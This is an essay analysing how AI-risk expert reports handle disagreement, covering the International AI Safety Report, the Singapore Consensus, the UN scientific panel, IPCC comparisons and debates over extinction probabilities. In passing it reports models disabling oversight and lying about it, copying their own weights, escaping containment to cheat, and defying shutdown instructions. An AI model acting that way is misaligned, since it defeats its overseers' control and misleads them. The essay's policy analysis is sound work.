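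Most of the evidence in the chapter concerns the first condition. In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to new servers. The chapter gives the sceptics' reasons in a single sentence, which says they believe that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Some findings elsewhere in the chapter would support the sceptics. For example, AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. But the writers leave readers to connect these findings to the sceptics' position.

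### Jobs: one disagreement described in two ways

In their summary of the effects on jobs, Bengio and colleagues contrast economists who expect new jobs to make up for lost ones with economists who expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages. In the chapter itself, the first group is economists who predict modest effects on the economy as a whole, which is a different belief. If ten million people lose their jobs and ten million jobs appear elsewhere, total employment is unchanged, but the government might need a huge retraining programme that it wouldn't need if hardly anyone lost a job.

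The economists in the second group also make a conditional claim, that wages and employment could fall significantly if AI surpasses humans at nearly all tasks. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do so can agree with them. Bengio and colleagues cite one work both for this claim and for the claim that effects will be milder if AI stays narrow, improves gradually and spreads slowly. As the chapter explains, the dispute is about how capable AI will become and whether it will create new kinds of work. Economists are experts on the second question but not especially on the first.

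Readers can learn more about the evidence than about how many economists are on each side. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between overall employment and an occupation's exposure to AI or use of it. Other studies found that since late 2022, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen among early-career workers but held steady or grown among older workers. Both results can be true, because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of a national workforce. But the chapter doesn't give the size of the fall, so readers can't check whether it is too small to show up in the national totals.

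Studies of AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional conversation, have produced conflicting results. Some link heavy use to greater loneliness, while others found that chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on social health. Counting the experts on each side would help readers little. They need to know how each study worked, since a survey may find a link only because lonely people use companions more. A randomised trial avoids that problem. The passage gives the studies' findings but not their methods.

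### Reporting only the agreement

Singapore's government brought experts together on a narrower question, where AI safety research should go. The first Singapore Consensus came out of a conference in April 2025 and reflects priorities shared by over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. A second meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July. Contributors work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and for their Chinese rivals Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

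The 2025 edition sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems in use. The 2026 edition added a fourth, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also has a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. It doesn't cover policy research. The organisers started with a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, circulated it to a steering committee and all participants, and revised it over several rounds to bring out "points of broad consensus". They don't state a threshold for consensus or report a vote.

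Leaving disputes out lets people agree even if they disagree about almost everything else. A researcher who fears losing control of AI and one who finds the idea absurd can both want safety tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. They expect opposite results, but a research funder can pay for the tests without deciding who is right. Competing companies can cooperate in the same way. Bengio and colleagues compare them to Boeing and Airbus, which share information about aviation safety.

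The drawback is that readers can't see which proposals the participants rejected or how close the decisions were. If 60% of them had thought a line of research urgent and 40% had thought it worthless, the document might not mention it, although a funder willing to take risks would want to know about it. The document also doesn't rank its seven policy areas, which include cyberattacks, child safety and loss of control, so it doesn't help a funder who can afford only two decide which to choose.

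A report that leaves out disagreements can still make disputable claims. The 2026 Consensus warns that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". Five months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had said it was difficult to assess how much material barriers still hinder people seeking biological weapons. New evidence may explain the stronger wording, but the Consensus does not indicate whether any contributors disagreed with it.

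The two documents also share contributors, so they don't confirm each other as independent studies would. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and sits on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus. He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, is a lead writer of the Consensus and a writer of the Safety Report. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang advise on the Safety Report and help steer the Consensus.

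### Criticisms of the Safety Report

One criticism is that the chair, Bengio, picks the writers and has strong opinions about AI. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published in September 2026, he told the Council that it faces "an unprecedented threat" and that companies offer no convincing technical solutions. The Safety Report is much more cautious. Its rules require a breadth of views, and its contributors include people who disagree with Bengio. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but also Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. Eighteen companies and about 30 civil society organisations reviewed a draft.

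These safeguards work well against a one-sided text but less well against a narrow choice of subjects, because reviewers mostly respond to what is already in a draft. None of the 33 writers lists an employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Nominees and reviewers from those regions can correct a sentence about jobs in Kenya, for example, but they are less able to get a new chapter written. Some nominees also consult colleagues at home. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, describes acting as a conduit for the country's AI experts.

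Critics can also object to the report's emphasis on some risks over others. The interim report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2026 edition drops to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Respondents to the UN's 2024 poll were far more concerned about discrimination than about unintended actions by AI, yet the section on loss of control has grown from three pages to eight. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scientific synthesis is most useful where the evidence is thinnest, and that other bodies, including the UN's panel, cover the wider effects. This division of labour is sensible if officials read those bodies' work too, but an official who reads only the Safety Report could take a missing section to mean that the risk is small.

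The hardest criticism to answer is that the report goes out of date too quickly, and its writers accept much of it. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which introduced the first Key Update in October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl concede that the field moves "far too fast for a single annual report".

The 2026 edition, which used evidence from before December 2025, reported that AI agents could reliably complete software tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. It also reported that the length of tasks AI could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By April 2026, AI could complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That increase took about five months, compared with about 18 months at the earlier rate.

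The loss of control chapter's description of current abilities has become outdated even faster. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities, in specific laboratory settings. In September, Bengio told the Security Council that agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, and had launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own. The chapter's three conditions for loss of control are as useful as before, because they don't depend on what any particular model can do. Drafters could keep explanations like these in the main report and describe the state of the technology in a dated annex that they replace every few months.

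Errors can also be introduced after the report is written. The chair's press release says that AI can complete some tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". The report's half-hour figure is for tasks that AI completes *reliably*, a word the press release omits. Whoever has the final say over the report should approve its press release with the same care.

### Four ways to write a disputed sentence

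Suppose 20 authors are writing about the chance that an AI agent will cause a nationwide power cut within five years. Fourteen of them put it at 8%, four at 40% and two at 0.5%. They could handle the disagreement in four ways.

| Method | Possible sentence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common wording | "AI agents could cause a nationwide power cut within five years." | All 20 can sign it because it says so little |
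| Minority view | "Most authors think this unlikely. Four put the chance at about 40%, because grid operators are giving agents more control." | Can give a weak objection the same prominence as a strong one |
| Confidence level | "This is unlikely (a chance below one in three). Confidence is low, because few studies exist." | Hides the four authors who disagree |
| Poll of the authors | "The median estimate is 8%, and the answers range from 0.5% to 40%." | Gives no reasons, and describes only these 20 people |

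Shared wording works best when the dispute is about words. Bengio and colleagues define deception in AI as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. They point out that this definition doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, so people who disagree about machine minds can still agree on an experiment's result. But a definition that suits one document may not suit another. The Safety Report uses "systemic risks" for risks from the widespread use of AI across society, while the EU's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A legislator who copies a sentence about systemic risks from the report into a note on the Act could change its meaning.

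A minority note is most useful when it gives readers an argument they can examine, so it should state the dissenters' reason, how many authors share it and what evidence would change their minds. Writers should have the same right as government nominees to add one. Printed disagreement can dominate news coverage, which may worry chairs. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* led with the disputes in the 2024 interim report. But that headline was accurate, and officials may trust the whole report less if they later discover that it hid a dispute.

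A joint report needs separate scales for the chance of an event and the quality of the evidence. An expert can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads but have little confidence in a 5% estimate for a disaster that nobody has studied. The writers should define each term before drafting, as climate scientists do when they use "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. Otherwise they may agree on a word while each has a different number in mind.

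A poll takes little effort and works best before anyone drafts the disputed passage. If the authors answer anonymously, junior writers can disagree with the chair without anyone knowing, and the answers show which disputes need space in the text. In the example, a poll would reveal the four authors at 40% before anyone wrote "unlikely" and left their view out. The chair could then ask them to draft the minority note and ask one of the other 16 to write the reply.

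## Setting up a standing international panel

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit, and any government can decline to back an edition, as the United States did in 2026. A standing panel has a legal mandate and members with fixed terms, so its work can continue whoever hosts the next summit. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the first global standing panel on AI. Its founders had to decide how much say to give governments, because letting governments shape the findings makes them more likely to accept the results but makes other readers less likely to believe them.

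### A mandate without recommendations

The UN General Assembly set up the panel in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write one report a year reviewing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. Their work does not cover military AI.

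The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". When the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, Uruguay asked on behalf of the Group of 77 and China whether the first report would contain concrete recommendations. Bengio said it would not, because recommendations would quickly politicise the panel (UN, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). At the launch on 1 July, according to another UN transcript, Ressa said that this restraint makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Avoiding recommendations also limits what the panel can offer. When a journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release, the co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their role.

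A panel can avoid prescribing policy partly through how it words its findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes, for example, that better access to computing power would reduce the dependence of countries that lag behind. A government can accept that statement even if it doesn't mind being dependent. But the panel also writes, in a passage on neglected languages and cultures, that "Proactive investment is needed", which is effectively a recommendation.

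### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025. According to the panel's FAQ page, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, about 65 for each place. The UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the Secretary-General announced a list of 40 on 4 February 2026. The Assembly appointed them eight days later.

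The resolution told the Secretary-General to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender. It allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. It did not exclude people who work for AI companies.

The panel's 19 women and 21 men hold 37 nationalities. Fifteen come from the UN's Western group, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The Western share is 38%, compared with half in the UN's 2024 poll. Applicants put themselves forward and the selectors sought balance, so a majority view on the panel is not evidence of a majority view among AI researchers.

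The Assembly had created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's press summary. 117 states voted in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Inquirer reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote, so 61% of the membership voted in favour.

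Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing that member's close links to state institutions. The Assembly voted on all 40 candidates as a single list. This kept the 193 member states from blocking individual candidates for political reasons, but it also left Ukraine's complaint about a conflict of interest unresolved.

Governments also keep some power over the panel's future. In the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel. That session starts a few months after the first full annual report is due and well before the members' terms end in February 2029. Members who want the panel to continue therefore have a reason not to offend too many governments.

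### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* 120 days later. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. They divided into seven working groups by preference, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions.

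The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists the seven domains that the report covers:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in health, education, farming and research
- effects on the economy
- the environment, systems and security
- democracy, human rights and information
- child safety, personal autonomy, and the flourishing of individuals and cultures
- how reliable AI is, and how people manage and govern it

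The panel's central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Tests are also becoming less informative, because models may have memorised the answers or may detect that they are being tested. The panel adds that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that there are a growing number of cases in which they don't.

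A second group of findings concerns who controls the technology. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China has 15%. People use more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. Governments and other bodies use dozens of governance instruments but rarely measure whether the instruments work.

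The panel gives a figure on employment that is missing from the Safety Report's chapter on jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel presents this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the panel specifies young workers only for the American figure, so age could also explain the gap.

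In September, the panel showed it could work faster than a yearly cycle. Its first thematic brief, announced in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), assessed a serious incident with AI agents. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates the incident to July. The panel released the brief less than 12 weeks later, on 21 September, as an "advance unedited version", in time for world leaders' annual meeting in New York. However, Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

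The panel also chose its subject quickly. In June, Ressa had mentioned the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments among possible briefs. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* why the panel started with AI agents instead. A panel that responds to events can't follow a fixed list, but it could publish a paragraph on why it chose each topic.

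### What "a broad consensus" covers

According to its disclaimer, the preliminary report represents "a broad consensus among its members", but "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This wording fits different levels of agreement. Suppose the report makes 100 claims, and each member rejects ten of them. The 400 rejections might be spread evenly, so that each claim has the support of 36 of the 40 members. Or half the panel might reject each of the same 20 claims, while everyone accepts the other 80. The disclaimer would be true in both cases, but in the second, a government would want to know which 20 claims were disputed.

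Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) responded to the panel's report a week after it was published, in a paper titled *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They object that the panel played down disagreements even though it has a mandate to document them. They want it to say what counts as consensus, how it handles minority positions and how strong the evidence is for each position.

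Bengio had partly answered them in June. The panel worried that one member's objection could block the whole report, so it let everyone review the text a final time and choose "go" or "no-go". The report would have recorded any "no-go" at the end, but nobody chose it. This procedure prevents a single veto and lets a determined dissenter be heard, but it is a poor way to discover smaller disagreements. A member who doubts three paragraphs out of sixty pages is unlikely to publicly reject the whole report.

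The co-chairs also describe the agreement differently. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum on which all the members agree. Bengio said that reaching consensus sometimes meant writing about things on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. If a majority was enough, some members may find parts of the report too alarming, and those parts would not belong to a minimum that everyone accepts. In February, Britain had asked the panel to agree on procedures for managing differences of opinion and to publish them, which would make clear which co-chair's description is right.

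### Interests and funders

Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and appointed members to keep those disclosures up to date. It requires donations to the panel to be public but doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. It also doesn't specify how to handle a disclosed interest, such as whether a member with shares in an AI company may write about that company.

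Tucker and colleagues know that the donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. They know even less about the members' interests. The panel's website gives members' affiliations, which don't reveal shares, consulting fees or research grants. Tucker and colleagues say these gaps prevent outsiders from ruling out improper influence, but stress that the gaps are not evidence of it. The critics also have connections, which they or their publisher disclose. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

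The question matters because Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. These members may understand the most advanced systems better than anyone else on the panel, but they are also assessing their employers' products. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a stricter rule that would have barred people with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee, allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group, and given companies a separate advisory council. The panel could then have drawn on the companies' knowledge without giving their staff a vote on the annual report.

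In defending the panel's independence, Ressa told the Assembly that disclosure is continuous, that support staff have limited roles and that few people can see the panel's documents or attend its meetings. When members suspect undue influence, they raise it with one another. Ressa described interest in the panel's work as healthy and distinguished it from interference. The FAQ page adds that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

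These safeguards protect the panel from outside pressure, but most of them also require outsiders to trust it. Closed meetings, for example, keep lobbyists out but also prevent critics from checking who argued for what. The European Union's questions to the co-chairs reflected both concerns. It wanted members' employers to have no access to the deliberations, and it wanted the panel to be transparent about its contacts with outside experts.

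According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN panel could adopt the IPCC's model and still protect its members' privacy. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency's model, and add that members with a conflict of interest should withdraw from the relevant decisions.

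There is also disagreement about who should run the secretariat. Oweke writes that governments did not want to entrust it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and asked for support from a working group of many UN agencies instead. According to the FAQ page, the office and its head coordinate the secretariat, which includes members from two other agencies. The secretariat gives the panel "substantive support" on request but does not direct its scientific work. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation, because the office has policy aims of its own.

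### A definition without developers

Another criticism concerns a paragraph in which the panel's report describes AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this with earlier definitions. In 2019, the OECD wrote that AI systems pursue "human-defined objectives" and "are designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design, but the UN panel left it out, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio argues that a reader of the panel's version could forget that people build these systems and choose what they are for.

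A model can acquire objectives in training that nobody wrote down, so a law that covered only "human-defined objectives" might not apply to its developer. That is a good reason to avoid this part of the 2019 wording, but the phrase "designed to operate" doesn't have the same problem, and the panel could have kept it.

Elsewhere in the report, the panel does acknowledge the developers' role. It writes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release often "sit inside private firms", and Salvaggio quotes a passage in which the panel identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. Salvaggio's concern is still reasonable, because legislators tend to copy definitions without the chapters that follow them. A ministry that borrows this definition should add who designs the system, who sets its objectives and who puts it into use.

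### Three choices the climate panel made differently

Diplomats often compare the UN panel with the IPCC, which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The two bodies differ in who picks the authors, whether governments approve the summary, and how the authors express confidence.

| Choice | Climate panel | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau that governments elect selects from them | Anyone may apply, the Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
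| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line and by consensus | The panel's members |
| How authors express confidence | Fixed terms for the strength of the evidence and for probability | Ordinary words such as "may" and "could" in the executive summary |

Governments that nominate authors have a stake in the result, and the IPCC can choose different authors to suit each report's subject. But a government can leave its critics off its list. Ressa told the Assembly that the Philippine government had tried to jail her. Someone in that position could hardly count on an official nomination, but could answer an open call. The UN panel's weakness is that the same 40 people must cover everything from computer chips to child development for three years, with only informal help from outside experts. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominations, according to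 Oweke, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but not the long chapters behind them. As delegates edit a draft summary, its authors check that each change still matches the chapters. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it in a later negotiation, which helps a lot when countries are arguing over who should cut emissions. But governments can also remove what embarrasses them. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, they cut a summary's charts of emissions by country income group, although the data stayed in the full report.

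Consensus also becomes harder as the group grows. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is then 67% (0.99⁴⁰) among the UN panel's 40 members and 14% (0.99¹⁹⁵) among the IPCC's 195 governments. In practice, delegates usually rewrite a sentence until nobody objects, so sentences more often become vague than get dropped. Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

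Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise for AI, in which an elected council of 40 states would approve the annual report, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. They expected governments that had approved a report to publicize it and use it more. The General Assembly instead gave governments no vote on the text.

Requiring governments to approve the report would probably not have won over the United States, which objects to the UN having such a panel at all. The United States could have blocked the report under a consensus rule, but would have needed allies to change the text under a two-thirds rule. Other governments have welcomed the independence they gave the panel, but they also try to steer it. India told the co-chairs that risks should not become the panel's sole focus, and Russia asked for a politically neutral text limited to non-military uses. Both countries can ignore the report,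 but they cannot edit it.

The third choice is how to word findings so that readers can tell well-tested ones from informed guesses. IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "very likely" for at least 90%.

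The UN panel's executive summary reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, which is an experimental finding. It also warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is a judgement about the future. Confidence ratings would make this difference clearer. The first claim might be rated "high confidence" and the second "low confidence", and both would still deserve ministers' attention. Agreeing on ratings takes time, and 40 people with six weeks to write could reasonably use "may" instead, but the panel has much longer for its 2027 report.

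Fixed terms for confidence can also make a report more candid. Members who disagree about whether to include a warning might agree to print it labelled "low confidence" instead of weakening it or leaving it out.

### Where the comparison with climate fails

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double ten times in a six-year cycle, growing more than a thousandfold. In a yearly cycle it would double between 1.7 and three times, so AI could handle tasks about three to eight times as long by the time the next report came out. Delays from line-by-line government approval would therefore do much more damage to the usefulness of a report on AI than to one on climate, where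 a finding about sea level remains useful for years.

The second difference is who holds the evidence. Climate scientists collect most of their data independently of oil companies, from weather stations, satellites and ice cores, and publish it for others to check. AI developers, by contrast, can keep their unreleased models, training data and records of misuse secret. The UN panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

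Tucker and colleagues criticize the panel for relying on this kind of evidence while warning about it. The point is fair, though the benchmark scores in the report's main chart come from data compiled by Epoch AI, not from the developers' announcements. The panel has few alternatives, because its mandate is to review existing research and nothing in the resolution lets it demand documents or test a model. More reviewers and a longer review would catch mistakes in published papers but would not reveal a failed safety test that a company never published.

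Copying the IPCC's procedures would therefore solve only part of the problem. The panel points to independent testing, like that for medicines and aircraft, and to mandatory reporting of serious incidents. Until governments require these, the panel could at least label each important finding by who produced the evidence, so readers can tell a company's account of its own model from an outside test.

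### Two global reports and one shared chair

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, but the two bodies' reports differ, most of all in scope. The Safety Report covers the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, and the safeguards against them, in technical detail. The UN panel also assesses benefits, and gives more space to development, languages, human rights and children. For a ministry that wants to know how well a technical safeguard works, the Safety Report is the better starting point. The UN panel's report is the better place to learn why AI tools have helped patients in some health systems but not others, since it found measurable benefits where clinics could already refer patients and provide follow-up care.

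They also differ in who controls the text. Bengio has the final say over the Safety Report, but is one of 40 members who sign off the UN report. The panel's *Preliminary Report* therefore shows what a much more varied group was willing to publish. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises it for treating developing countries as more than recipients of technology, and notes that two Chinese scientists are among its authors. This is some evidence that broad membership makes a report easier to accept in places where a British-hosted one might seem foreign.

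The UN panel's work still overlaps with the Safety Report. The panel names general-purpose AI as its report's main topic, which is also the Safety Report's, and both reports describe the same "evidence dilemma". Tucker and colleagues argue that the UN report emphasises the most advanced models and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this reflects the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not question those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranks topics.

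The panel could reduce the overlap by citing the Safety Report for the technical risks of advanced models and focusing on subjects the report leaves out. Two of the briefs Ressa mentioned in June, on the environment and on child safety, would be a good start.

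## Deciding how much weight expert opinion deserves

Officials still have to decide how much to rely on the surveys, forecasts and joint reports. The sharpest dispute is over estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, because governments could use those estimates to justify very costly measures.

### The case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. Both are computer scientists who have contributed to the International AI Safety Report. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a theory, or by showing a record of accurate forecasts.

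Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. People have tried comparisons with the industrial revolution and with the extinction of animal species, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use theory to work out from them how often large ones should occur. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.

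Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster's record tells us almost nothing about how well they forecast very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts before their Brier scores showed that the other was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing.

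The figure of a trillion comes from a poorly suited test, in which only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the two forecasters to differ. If both forecast the same events, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, about 800 events are enough to tell them apart. The cautious forecaster would expect eight of those events to happen, but on average only four would. Organisers could therefore detect exaggeration about rare industrial accidents, for example, but they couldn't show that skill at forecasting accidents carries over to extinction. The lack of events similar to extinction therefore remains the stronger objection.

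Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops a company from publishing its model owes the company an explanation, and citing the experts' median of 3% is not an explanation if the experts can't say how they arrived at that number. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development. They don't object to forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs.

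In their essay, they advise anyone who does use the extinction estimates to prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts'. That advice now looks poor, because the superforecasters did worse than the experts on the AI questions that have since been resolved.

### The case for stating them anyway

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, commented on a draft of that essay. About six weeks after it came out, he defended such forecasts in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He points out that legislators who hold hearings on AI risk already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely say how big they think it is. Once someone publishes a number, others can say whether they are more or less worried and explain why. Researchers can also track the numbers over time,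 as an American survey of professional forecasters has done for the economy since the 1960s.

A calculation supports Karger's point. Suppose a measure would cost $100 million and halve the chance of a $100 billion loss. The measure is worth the money if that chance is above 0.2%, so a minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. If the measure cost $1 billion, the break-even chance would be 2%.

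Suppose one group of advisers puts the chance at 0.4% and another at 3%. The $100 million measure is worthwhile on either estimate, so the minister can adopt it without deciding whom to believe. The $1 billion measure is worthwhile only if the second group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates, as the first measure does, but the minister needs the disputed estimates to tell which measures qualify.

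Stating probabilities also commits people in advance. The sceptics in the institute's eight-week debate put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%. They said they would raise it to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and they gave such a finding about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. Officials can hold them to these figures. Without them, a sceptic could respond to the finding by saying that it had always been likely.

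Karger concedes that nobody knows how to get reliable answers about very unlikely events, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number given without reasons. The two sides agree that forecasts need reasons, since Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence.

### The case for acting before the evidence is clear

The evidence dilemma is the risk that clear evidence will come too late to use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't say what governments should do about it, but when the panel's report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act without delay, saying that "the cost of waiting is rising", according to Xinhua.

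The argument for precaution is that wrongly allowing a dangerous AI system can be worse than wrongly delaying a harmless one. Delaying a harmless system by a year deprives people of a year of its benefits, while a disaster caused by a dangerous system could be irreversible. A government that accepts this argument doesn't need to know whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 10% to justify precaution.

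A precautionary argument still needs some reason to think that the risk is more than negligible, or it would also justify preparing for an alien invasion. Precaution can also do irreversible harm, such as when patients die while a useful medical system waits for approval. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident about what increases it either. The objection is fair, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave the argument for their claim for later.

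The three positions differ mainly on these premises:

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Forecasting researchers | Supporters of precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probability without data or theory guide policy? | No | Yes, as a starting point that others can challenge | It only has to be more than negligible |
| Who has to justify their estimate? | Those who want restrictions | Everyone whose decision depends on one | Those who want to release the system |
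| Which mistake is worse? | Restricting people because of a guess | Hiding the guess | Acting too late |

### Asking how much the experts don't know

Some of the disagreement may come from asking for a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, compares the problem to rolling a die after seeing only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Most people would put the probability of a star at one in three, which hides the fact that half the die is unknown.

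Lohn applies this to the eight-week debate, in which one group's estimate was 250 times the other's. Suppose experts divide 100 points among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, and their probability of a catastrophe is the points for it divided by the total points for and against it.

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
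| Sceptics | 0.05 | 49.95 | 50 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05 | 0.15 | 99.8 | 25% |

In these invented answers, the two groups agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn therefore recommends that officials keep asking for the probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

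The answers would still be judgements, and combining them is harder than averaging probabilities. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will occur, the combined figure depends on what they believe about the remaining 85% and 80%. Lohn calculates a combined certainty of 32% if the remainder is ignorance. If the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the result is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. An official should therefore look at the separate answers before anyone combines them.

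### Why 272 experts may count as ten

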